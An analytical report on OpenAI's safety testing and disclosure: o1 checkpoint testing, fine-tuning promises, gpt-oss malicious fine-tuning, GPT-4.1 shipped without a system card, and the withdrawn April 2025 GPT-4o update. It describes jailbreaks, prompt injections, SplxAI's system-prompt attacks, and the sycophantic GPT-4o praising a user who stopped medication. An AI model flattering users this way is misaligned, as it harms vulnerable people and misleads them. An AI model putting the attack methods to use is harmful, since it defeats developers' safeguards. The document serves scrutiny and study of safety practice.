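Under the framework, any non-trivial change in ability called for new tests. If the checkpoint did worse than o1-preview on many tests and the released model was better in every meaningful way, the change between them looks non-trivial. The change would matter even if, as OpenAI could argue, the released model had only become better at following instructions, not more knowledgeable or skilled. A model that ignores instructions can fail a test of something it is able to do, so the checkpoint could have failed tests that the released o1, the model an attacker would use, would have passed.

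METR's work suggests that o1 could do more than its test scores indicated. After METR adapted its scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task), the earlier checkpoint performed about as well as people given two hours per task. METR estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, caused by problems such as incorrect tool use. One of its researchers later said that with previous models, about half of such problems had been easy to fix.

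Mowshowitz thought o1 might deserve a medium score in more categories but would have been surprised if it deserved a high one, which seems right. OpenAI's next model, the smaller o3-mini, scored medium for autonomy in January 2025, so o1 may have deserved medium there too, instead of low. OpenAI could still have released o1 with a medium score. Testing the wrong checkpoint was a serious lapse in method, but there is no good evidence that it led OpenAI to release a model it should have held back under its framework.

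### How close the versions were

The Financial Times reported a similar complaint about checkpoints in its April 2025 article on shrinking test schedules. According to The Decoder, a former technical employee told the newspaper that testing checkpoints instead of the finished model was bad practice, and OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. City AM also reported that OpenAI defended its testing of "near final" models.

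This reply does not apply to o1, if Roon's account is right, but it does apply to o3-mini. In the o3-mini system card, OpenAI (2025) specified which tests it had run on each of two versions of the model. It used a near-final checkpoint for the outside red teaming and for two persuasion tests with human participants, and the launched version for everything else. The launched version had the same base model as the checkpoint, with small improvements from further training.

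The split makes sense because recruiting people for a persuasion study takes time, while a company can quickly rerun an automated test on a new version. It also suggests that OpenAI could have avoided most of the trouble with o1, as it did with o3-mini less than two months later.

OpenAI wrote that it had "determined" that the older results remained valid for o3-mini, but it didn't explain how. It could have run the same automated tests on both versions and published the difference, which, if small, would have supported its claim better than the words "nearly identical".

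Early checkpoints are still worth testing. In its 2024 list of safety practices, OpenAI said it had used weaknesses in earlier versions of GPT-4o to build tests for later ones. Outsiders also need time with a model before its launch, so they will often get a version that is still changing, as the original evaluators of GPT-4 did in 2022.

### The promise to fine-tune

In the first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) promised to run its evaluations on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector" and on base models with well-chosen prompts.

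Fine-tuning can reveal a dangerous ability in two ways. OpenAI can train a model to stop refusing, so that it answers a question about growing a pathogen as fully as it can. OpenAI can also train the model to do the dangerous task better, for example by having it practice finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The framework's wording suggests the second kind of training, which is more demanding, and most of the criticism is about whether OpenAI did it.

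In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called OpenAI's vision of testing task-specific versions of its models "truly laudable and great" and said no other company had committed to such testing. But after reviewing the public reports, he found it unclear whether OpenAI was following through. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, wrote more bluntly in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had "ignored" the part about fine-tuning.

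The system cards support Adler's more cautious version:

| Model | Version used in the Preparedness tests | Fine-tuning that OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Several during training, with a final round before launch | A version trained not to refuse, and custom training "where relevant" |
| o1, December 2024 | An earlier checkpoint | Versions trained not to refuse, with custom training listed as a method |
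| o3-mini, January 2025 | The launched version for most tests | A version trained not to refuse, and custom training "where relevant" |
| o3, April 2025 | Intermediate versions and candidates for release | Versions trained not to refuse, for biology |

OpenAI clearly fine-tuned models to remove refusals, but results from models trained for a particular kind of misuse are much harder to find. The o3-mini card has one set, from a test of whether models could carry out steps of laboratory work on a computer. Its 16 rows of results include many versions of OpenAI's models, but the only one labeled as fine-tuned is GPT-4o, by then an old model.

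The fine-tuned GPT-4o scored poorly, but it completed 10% of its attempts at a task involving AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Every other model, including o3-mini, failed that task every time. With ten attempts per task, the 10% was probably a single success, so it is weak evidence. Still, if fine-tuning helped an old model do something that newer ones could not, OpenAI had a reason to try it on the newer ones. Fine-tuning did not help with everything, since the same model always failed to order DNA online or find the genetic sequence of the Ebola virus, which o3-mini usually found.

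The Decoder, summarizing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had run these specialized tests only on older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that there was no standard requirement for processes such as fine-tuning, that it followed best practices, and that it was open about its methods. OpenAI was right that there was no industry standard, but its critics were citing a rule OpenAI had set for itself.

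OpenAI may have done more fine-tuning than it published. The phrase "where relevant" allows for that, but readers can't check. The published results therefore support "rarely" but not "ignored". The original promise covered GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* was the first under the second framework, which had replaced the original wording that same month. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found both models below the High threshold in every category.

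One reader objected that nobody can test a model's most capable version before release, because users will later build better tools around it. Adler largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have their own specialized versions and do not seem to test those either.

Another objection is that criminals cannot freely fine-tune a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, because OpenAI can monitor how customers use its fine-tuning service and close their accounts. That lowers the risk, but the test had other purposes besides measuring misuse by people with their own fine-tuned copies. Mowshowitz pointed out when the first framework appeared that no small team can draw as much out of a model as the internet will after release. Giving the testers a stronger version than the public will have is one way to make up for this.

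Another of Adler's readers had helped start work on dangerous-capability tests in 2022. He recalled warning colleagues that the work would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of the tests. They agreed that this would happen, and almost three years later he was sad that fine-tuning was still not the norm. His warning goes too far, since even a weak test is useful if it finds a danger. But a weak test that finds nothing is a problem if the company treats the result as reassurance.

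### How small gains can add up

The effects of these omissions could add up. Suppose a company scores models from 0 to 100 on a test of biological skills and considers a model dangerous at 60. It tests a checkpoint two weeks before launch. Training in those two weeks adds 5 points, and fine-tuning for the task would add another 9.

| Version (all numbers invented) | Score | Reaches 60? |
|---|---|---|
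| The checkpoint the company tested | 48 | No |
| The released model | 53 | No |
| The checkpoint, fine-tuned for the task | 57 | No |
| The released model, fine-tuned for the task | 62 | Yes |

The company sees only the 48 and concludes that it has 12 points to spare. It would have found the danger only by fine-tuning the final model and testing the result. Testing the final model without fine-tuning, or fine-tuning the earlier checkpoint, would still have missed it.

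Without that test, the company can use a safety buffer. It estimates how much the model could gain after testing and adds this to the score before comparing it with the threshold. A buffer of 15 points has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 60 to 45. The checkpoint's score of 48 becomes 63, so the company has to add safeguards or investigate further before release.

A 10-point buffer would be too small, because the adjusted score would be 58 and the company would release a model that could reach 62. If the buffer is too large, it will delay harmless models. A checkpoint that scored 46 would set off the alarm at 45 even if it could never get above 50. The best way to choose the size is to fine-tune some earlier models as hard as possible and measure how much they improve.

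### When an earlier version is good enough

The safety buffer is also the best argument for testing checkpoints. Stein-Perlman, though highly critical of OpenAI, argued that a company that won't delay a release would do better to have a safety buffer than to do all its testing beforehand. Delays are costly and, in his view, usually unnecessary.

The argument for testing a near-final version is good, particularly after the hurried tests of GPT-4o. If the last weeks of training add 2 points to a model's score and a hurried test underestimates the score by 10, an unhurried test of the near-final version gives a better estimate than a hurried test of the final one.

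The last stage of training can matter more than its length suggests. Two versions with the same final training may differ very little, while a version that has missed part of it may use tools badly or stop too soon. Roon explained o1's low scores this way. A quick automated check of the final model would guard against unexpected differences, and the company could still do most of its testing earlier.

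OpenAI also had not clearly adopted the policy that this argument supports. It repeatedly wrote in its system cards that its results were only a lower bound on what a model could do. It also said that when a score "looks like it is approaching" a threshold, the Safety Advisory Group analyzes the data further before deciding. That works as an informal buffer, but OpenAI did not say how close a score had to be. Stein-Perlman found no mention of a safety buffer in the second framework either.

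Buffers have become more important since then, because some dangers now arise before a model is finished, and developers cannot wait for the final version to decide whether to continue training. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which requires safeguards during development. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

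### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Anyone can download and change such a model, and the developer cannot take it back. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as OpenAI could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) called this malicious fine-tuning.

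OpenAI researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained separate versions for biology and for hacking, using the same methods OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

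For biology, the researchers trained gpt-oss on web searching and specialist questions. Early experiments had shown that it was weakest at finding errors in laboratory procedures, so they had o3 insert mistakes into real procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. For hacking, they gave gpt-oss security tools and 264 practice challenges, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

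The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, from idea to release, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in procedures, even after training on that task.

The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, it did about as well as o3 on average. It was generally the best of the open-weight models in the comparison, though on most tests another open model already came close to the ordinary gpt-oss. The comparison understates what the other open models could do, because the researchers did not fine-tune them.

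The hacking training raised scores on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. Without hints, neither the model nor o3 could complete any of the five exercises in simulated computer networks. The researchers also tried training on successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but no such method added more than four percentage points. They traced most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and abandoning promising approaches, which practice at hacking did not fix.

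These results help OpenAI's case in one respect. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to web browsing. OpenAI was already removing refusals when it tested its earlier models, so the specialized training it left out might have added only a few points. A few points would rarely change a decision about a model far below the threshold, but they could have mattered for o3, which was close to the threshold in biology.

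The study probably missed some of what a determined attacker could achieve. Its training sets were fairly small, and the hacking set contained no real flaws unknown to the software's makers. In biology, it mainly compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 trained not to refuse, so "below o3" is reassuring only if OpenAI had judged o3 correctly. Wallace and colleagues disclosed that they had tested a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss. They said the final model had similar abilities, and warned that their figures would not exactly match those in the model card, which came from the released version. OpenAI could have given the same plain explanation for o1.

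OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. The researchers left out the third category, self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from the threshold and that modest fine-tuning was unlikely to bring it much closer.

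OpenAI therefore had the skill and computing power to do what it had promised in 2023, including for models it kept on its own servers. METR, which reviewed the study's methods, received early results from malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had released in April 2025 (METR, 2025). An open-weight release justified more effort because OpenAI could not correct a mistake afterward. But OpenAI could at least repeat the exercise occasionally on its closed models and use the results to set a buffer for those it does not fine-tune.

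METR made 17 recommendations, limited to changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR's tally was eight. One recommendation exposed a fault in the test on laboratory procedures that had been overstating models' scores. OpenAI corrected the fault and reran the test. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. It removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but said its conclusions had not changed.

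METR also asked OpenAI for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first described a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them. METR therefore could not work out how far below the thresholds the fine-tuned gpt-oss was.

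## Deep research and GPT-4.1, released without a safety report

Most people can learn how OpenAI tested a model for safety only from its system card, and in early 2025 the company twice launched a product without one. It released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, on February 2 and published the card 23 days later. It released GPT-4.1 on April 14 and never published a card.

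Never publishing a system card is worse than publishing one late. When a card is late, customers have to decide whether to use the model without seeing the test results, but outsiders can check the company's decision to release the model once the card appears, as they eventually could with GPT-4o. Without a card, they may never learn which tests the company ran or how close the model came to a limit.

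OpenAI published most of its cards between GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the day of the launch:

| Release | Launch | System card | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | 87 |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 0 |
| o1 | December 5, 2024 | December 5, 2024 | 0 |
| o3-mini | January 31, 2025 | January 31, 2025 | 0 |
| Deep research | February 2, 2025 | February 25, 2025 | 23 |
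| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | February 27, 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | None | No card |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | 0 |

OpenAI's longest delay in publishing a system card came first, so its record did not simply get worse. It finished cards on time for its most capable models, including o3, which it launched two days after GPT-4.1. The card for o1 was also on time, but it gave results for the wrong checkpoint. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists GPT-4.1 as launched "before publishing its safety report", which suggests that a report followed, but none did.

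### What the deep research card contained

Deep research takes a question, searches and reads web pages, images and PDFs, runs its own code when that helps, and writes a report with links to its sources. It runs on an early version of o3 that OpenAI trained for browsing. OpenAI first offered it only to subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive plan for individuals.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) rates the model medium risk in all four categories of the first Preparedness Framework. It was the first OpenAI model to reach medium in cybersecurity.

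Without access to the web, deep research solved 47% of professional-level hacking challenges when given 12 attempts at each. With access it solved 70%, partly because it found solutions that people had posted online. To measure this effect, OpenAI looked at single attempts and excluded those in which the model had come across a hint or an answer. The success rate on professional challenges fell from 29.6% to 17.7%, about the same as without the web. OpenAI concluded that browsing probably did not make the model a better hacker.

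The biology results were more worrying. OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It used the same words about o3 two months later. A model that could give novices that help would have received a high score, which would have blocked its release. On 350 questions about fixing problems in virology experiments, a research version of the model without the final safety training scored 62%, above the human average. The launched model still did worse than experts at correcting faulty laboratory procedures, scoring 28% against the experts' median of 42%.

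OpenAI expected its models to cross the line soon and urged others to prepare, for instance by making dangerous materials harder to obtain, advice that would have been just as useful on February 2.

The card also contained information that ordinary users would have wanted. In OpenAI's tests of prompt injections with images, the most effective kind worked in 5 of 27 attempts before the company added protections and in 1 of 38 afterward. One outside red teamer used deep research to find the social media channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. OpenAI then trained the model further to refuse such requests.

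### Whether access for Pro subscribers counted as deployment

OpenAI could argue that the February 2 launch was limited and that the system card arrived in time for the wider release. This argument has some merit, because opening a tool to a small group first is often safer than giving it to everyone at once. OpenAI also wrote that it used the time before widening access for more human and automated testing of certain risks.

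But anyone willing to pay could subscribe to Pro, including people who wanted to misuse the tool. OpenAI also behaved as though the Pro launch counted as a release. It wrote that it had carried out its Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews before giving Pro users access, but it would not have needed to do so by then if the framework's release rule applied only later. That same month, OpenAI (2025) published a system card for GPT-4.5 on launch day, even though it described the launch as a research preview.

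If OpenAI's account of the testing is accurate, it followed its framework, which required a score before release but not a published card. The White House commitments asked for reports on significant public releases but set no deadline. The fair complaint is that OpenAI had scores and did not share them. On February 2, it could have published the four ratings on one page and added the details later. OpenAI gives few dates in the card, so readers can't tell which results it had by February 2 and which came from the extra testing.

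The timing was also awkward because OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025), an account of how the company was keeping its promises, is dated February 7, five days after Pro users got deep research. Before the summit, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, OpenAI said that system cards provide valuable insights into a model's risks.

### The claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model

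GPT-4.1 came in three sizes. OpenAI initially sold it only through its API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own software. It cost 26% less than GPT-4o for a typical query and could take in about eight times as much text.

OpenAI had still not published a system card by the next morning. Spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo told TechCrunch that the company would not publish one, because GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model".

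Amdo was mostly right about the model, judging by the scores OpenAI published in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*:

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing problems in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 33.2% | 38.0% | 41.0% | 49.3% |
| Coding exercises in several languages (Aider, whole files) | 51.6% | 30.7% | Not given | 64.6% | 66.7% |
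| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3% | 46.0% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 77.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 48.1% | 13.1% | 36.7% | 74.3% | 87.3% |

Few people would call GPT-4.1 the most capable model available in April 2025. It led on one important coding test but trailed OpenAI's reasoning models on the other and was well behind them in science and mathematics. OpenAI also had o3 almost ready. But Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1's performance gains made a safety report even more important.

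It is harder to see why this settled whether GPT-4.1 needed a card. The first Preparedness Framework, still in force on April 14, did not require a card for any model, frontier or otherwise. It did require new tests after any non-trivial gain in ability, and it banned the release of any model rated above medium risk, not only frontier models.

GPT-4.1 had made such a gain. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o low for autonomy. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* rated o3-mini medium, citing its improved coding and research engineering. GPT-4.1 then beat o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified, so it may well have deserved medium too. A medium rating would still have allowed the release, and OpenAI may have reached that rating internally. But system cards exist to report this sort of change, which could happen even in a model that was not at the frontier.

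### What OpenAI had told governments

OpenAI's best defense is that the reporting clause in the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier". GPT-4.1 was clearly outside the clause if "current" means the day of each release, but inside it if "current" means July 2023, when GPT-4 was among the best models. OpenAI's reading, the first, is more natural because under the second even cheap models would eventually have needed a report. The Seoul commitments covered models that merely matched the best, but they asked for transparency in general terms and did not require a report on each model.

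OpenAI's own description of when it publishes system cards seems to cover GPT-4.1. In its report to the G7's Hiroshima process, which came out the day after GPT-4.1, OpenAI wrote that it publishes them for "our frontier models and other significant launches". It had already published them for Sora, which generates video, and for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. In its launch post, OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "a significant step forward in the practical application of AI".

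A few lines later in the G7 report, however, OpenAI wrote that it "typically" releases cards for launches that advance the frontier or present new kinds of risk. Its attached list of cards omits GPT-4.1, but it also omits GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, two other cheaper versions of existing models. OpenAI was therefore fairly consistent in not giving GPT-4.1 a card. Its critics could reply that skipping such models was never a good habit, particularly when developers were likely to use them heavily.

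OpenAI could also have published an addendum, which takes less work than a full system card. The same list includes an addendum to GPT-4o's card for the model's image generator. A few pages with the new scores and a comparison with GPT-4o would have answered most of the criticism. OpenAI has since used addenda much more often. In late 2026, its *Deployment safety* page listed them even for updates to models the company had already released, such as an October update to GPT-6 Luna.

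### A defense from the following day's rules

Later in April, a spokesperson gave a different justification, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. The spokesperson cited the second Preparedness Framework, which covers any new deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards do not address. OpenAI could reasonably have thought that GPT-4.1 had no such chance, but it published the framework on April 15, the day after it launched the model.

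OpenAI's staff presumably knew what the new rules would contain, so they may have been applying them early. The public could not have known that on April 14. CyberScoop also got the order wrong, describing GPT-4.1 as the first model OpenAI had released since announcing the changes.

The spokesperson also cited the "current industry frontier" wording from 2023, which was at least in force on the day of the launch. It would have been a better first answer than Amdo's because it refers to an actual promise and its limits.

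### Voluntary, but promised

Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told TechCrunch that system cards are the industry's "main tool for transparency", but that no law required them, so each company could decide whether and when to publish one. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made many AI developers audit their models and publish safety evaluations.

Yet OpenAI had promised governments it would be more open about its models. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, it called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability. It had not promised a card for every model. But it had cited its cards to governments as evidence of accountability, so critics could fairly ask why a model it was selling to so many developers had none.

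Adler was already a critic of OpenAI. The week before, he and 11 other former employees had filed a proposed brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that a for-profit OpenAI might cut corners on safety. His remarks about system cards were milder, and he did not accuse OpenAI of breaking a rule by releasing GPT-4.1 without one.

The rules are no longer entirely voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to meet the basic requirements of several laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's AI Act. The California law also covers frontier models, so companies still have a reason to argue about which of their models count as frontier.

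Other companies were also slow to publish safety reports in early 2025. TechCrunch named Google among those that had "dragged their feet". Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, under an experimental label in March 2025 and published the model card some weeks later, in April. The case is closer to that of deep research than that of GPT-4.1, since Google did eventually publish. The delay was arguably more serious than either of OpenAI's that spring, because nobody disputed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a frontier model.

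### The Safety Evaluations Hub

OpenAI built GPT-4.1 for developers and launched it without a system card. A month later, on May 14, 2025, it gave the model a much larger audience by adding it to ChatGPT for paying subscribers. It also replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for all users, including free users. Michelle Pokrass, one of OpenAI's research leads, wrote in a post quoted by VentureBeat that the company had originally planned to keep GPT-4.1 in the API, but users asked for it in ChatGPT.

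Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, defended the decision that day. He wrote on X that GPT-4.1 added no new ways of interacting with the model and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence", so the safety considerations, "while substantial", were different from those for frontier models. He also said that OpenAI ran safety evaluations before the launch. If so, the missing safety report is harder to understand, because OpenAI would already have done the most demanding part of the work.

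OpenAI published some of the results the same day on a new website. On OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), readers can compare models on four kinds of test: requests for disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), factual errors, and conflicts between instructions. VentureBeat reported these scores for GPT-4.1, where 1 is perfect:

| Test | Score |
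|---|---|
| Avoiding unsafe answers, standard prompts | 0.99 |
| Avoiding unsafe answers, harder prompts | 0.86 |
| Resisting jailbreaks collected from human red teamers | 0.96 |
| Resisting the most effective jailbreaks in StrongReject, an academic test | 0.23 |
| Obeying the system's instructions when a user's conflict with them | 0.71 |
| Accuracy on short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.40 |
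| Accuracy on questions about people (PersonQA) | 0.63 |

The two jailbreak scores seem to conflict because they measure different things. For StrongReject, OpenAI scores each harmful prompt using only the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best on it. GPT-4.1's score of 0.23 therefore means that someone who knew the best techniques would usually succeed, not that most attacks worked. According to eWeek, scores for the models on the site ranged from 0.23 to 0.85, which puts GPT-4.1 at the bottom.

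VentureBeat took the 0.96 score as a sign of more robust safety in typical use, which is reasonable for typical users. The 0.23 score is more informative about misuse by determined attackers, who will look for a technique that works and keep using it. Developers who had been building on GPT-4.1 for a month would have benefited from seeing the 0.23 score on the first day.

OpenAI writes a system card for a launch, but it promised to update the site from time to time, so readers can use the site to compare old and new models on the same tests. OpenAI described the results as "a snapshot" and a subset of its evaluations. It advised people to read them alongside its system cards and Preparedness assessments, but GPT-4.1 had no system card. The site's four kinds of test do not cover biological weapons, hacking or autonomy, so outsiders still could not see whether GPT-4.1's gains in coding had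 changed its autonomy score.

### What SplxAI found

SplxAI, a company that sells security testing for AI products, published its own comparison of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on April 22, eight days after GPT-4.1's launch. *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) tested both models in a chatbot that SplxAI had built to give information about financial services. The chatbot's long system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) included rules against revealing passwords, discussing other subjects and recommending competitors. SplxAI ran more than 1,000 simulated attacks in 11 categories against both models.

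They used three versions of the system prompt:

1. The original, which suited GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 failed at least twice as many tests as GPT-4o. (SplxAI wrote "more than 2x" in its summary and three times in the body of its report.)

2. The original with small changes based on OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1. This made matters worse, and GPT-4.1 failed three times as many tests as GPT-4o. It carried out nearly 30% of requests outside the chatbot's purpose, compared with about 9% for GPT-4o.

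3. A new prompt, written from scratch for GPT-4.1. The model now rejected most of the attacks. SplxAI did not test GPT-4o with this prompt.

SplxAI thought this happened because GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions more literally. A developer can easily list what a chatbot should do, but it is nearly impossible to list everything it should not do. GPT-4o filled in more of the gaps by guessing what the developer would want. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that his team needed four to five hours to write a prompt that worked. He expected many businesses to switch models without doing this work, because OpenAI had presented GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to GPT-4o.

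The results are useful to a business running a chatbot, but they are not evidence of catastrophic danger. Many of the extra failures were harmless in themselves, such as SplxAI's examples of the chatbot answering trivia questions and converting units when it was supposed to discuss finance. SplxAI tested only one imaginary chatbot, and others cannot repeat the work exactly because the company kept its full set of attacks private. It also had a commercial interest in finding problems that its products could fix.

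SplxAI was a little unfair to OpenAI too. It complained that the launch announcement did not mention any need to change system prompts, but OpenAI did write there that GPT-4.1 "can be more literal", recommend explicit and specific prompts, and refer developers to a guide. However, OpenAI put this advice in a section on how well the model follows instructions, where a developer could easily take it as a tip for better results and miss what it meant for security.

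A system card would probably have given developers part of this warning. OpenAI says its cards include the evaluations on the Safety Evaluations Hub, so a card on April 14 should have contained the scores of 0.71 for conflicting instructions and 0.23 for jailbreaks, probably next to GPT-4o's. A careful developer would have seen from those scores that GPT-4.1 needed fresh testing. But the card would have shown that a prompt written for GPT-4o protected GPT-4.1 much less well only if OpenAI had run the same chatbot on both models, which its standard tests were not designed to do.

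## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew, April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later, OpenAI began withdrawing it because the update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which published two explanations and called its decision to launch "the wrong call".

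OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is short and mostly about remedies. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on May 2 and describes the review that the update had passed. In *2nd May 2025*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2025) compared the second explanation to a good postmortem of a system outage. He had found the first "relatively thin".

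### Four days in April

OpenAI started rolling out the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Altman announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

Other replies were more worrying. In one user report collected by Georgetown Law, a person told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model was fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

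By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This was a fast response, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### The review that the update passed

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch. For each one, it tests many small training changes separately, combines the promising ones into a single model and evaluates the result. The evaluation has four parts:

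| Part of the review | What OpenAI checks | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Performance on fixed sets of prompts covering math, coding, conversation and personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on checks | How the model comes across to in-house experts who spend time talking to it | Some experts felt that its behavior was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly whether malicious users can get harmful help, but also how the model answers questions about suicide and health | No failure reported |
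| Trial on a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI described only its safety tests as able to block a launch. These mostly covered malicious use and forbidden requests, but a sycophantic model can cause harm without either. OpenAI had some tests for invented facts and deception, but used them mainly to track progress. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the chatbot.

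That left the experts' unease as the only warning. OpenAI chose to launch the update, which had good test scores and happy users, even though some of its staff thought the model felt wrong.

### Why users' approval was weak evidence

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

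A small change in the weights given to the reward signals can be enough to teach a model to flatter users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65.

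This also undermines the trial that persuaded OpenAI to launch. OpenAI had trained the model to earn users' approval and then checked whether users approved. The model was likely to do well whether it had become more helpful or only more flattering, so OpenAI could not tell from the trial which had happened. The experts' opinion was more independent because they judged the model against the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, which includes not being sycophantic.

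The ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI said ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

### What the testers had noticed

In a later New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the warning more specifically than OpenAI did. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, they report that OpenAI had narrowed many candidate updates to a handful and tested them on users. Users preferred the answers from one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

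The Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH. One member said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI had written in May that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. OpenAI did acknowledge earlier discussions of sycophancy in GPT-4o, so perhaps nobody recorded it in the formal test results while colleagues discussed it freely on Slack. But if the people responsible for the model's tone had a channel about sycophancy before the launch, OpenAI's statement gives the wrong impression of how much it knew. OpenAI has not published the messages, which would settle this.

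In explaining why it released the update despite the warning, OpenAI emphasizes that users in the trial liked the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rate at which users returned had also become an important measure by April 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told them that the company looks at whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits often do show that, but people also return to a chatbot that flatters them.

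### A shortcut or a gap

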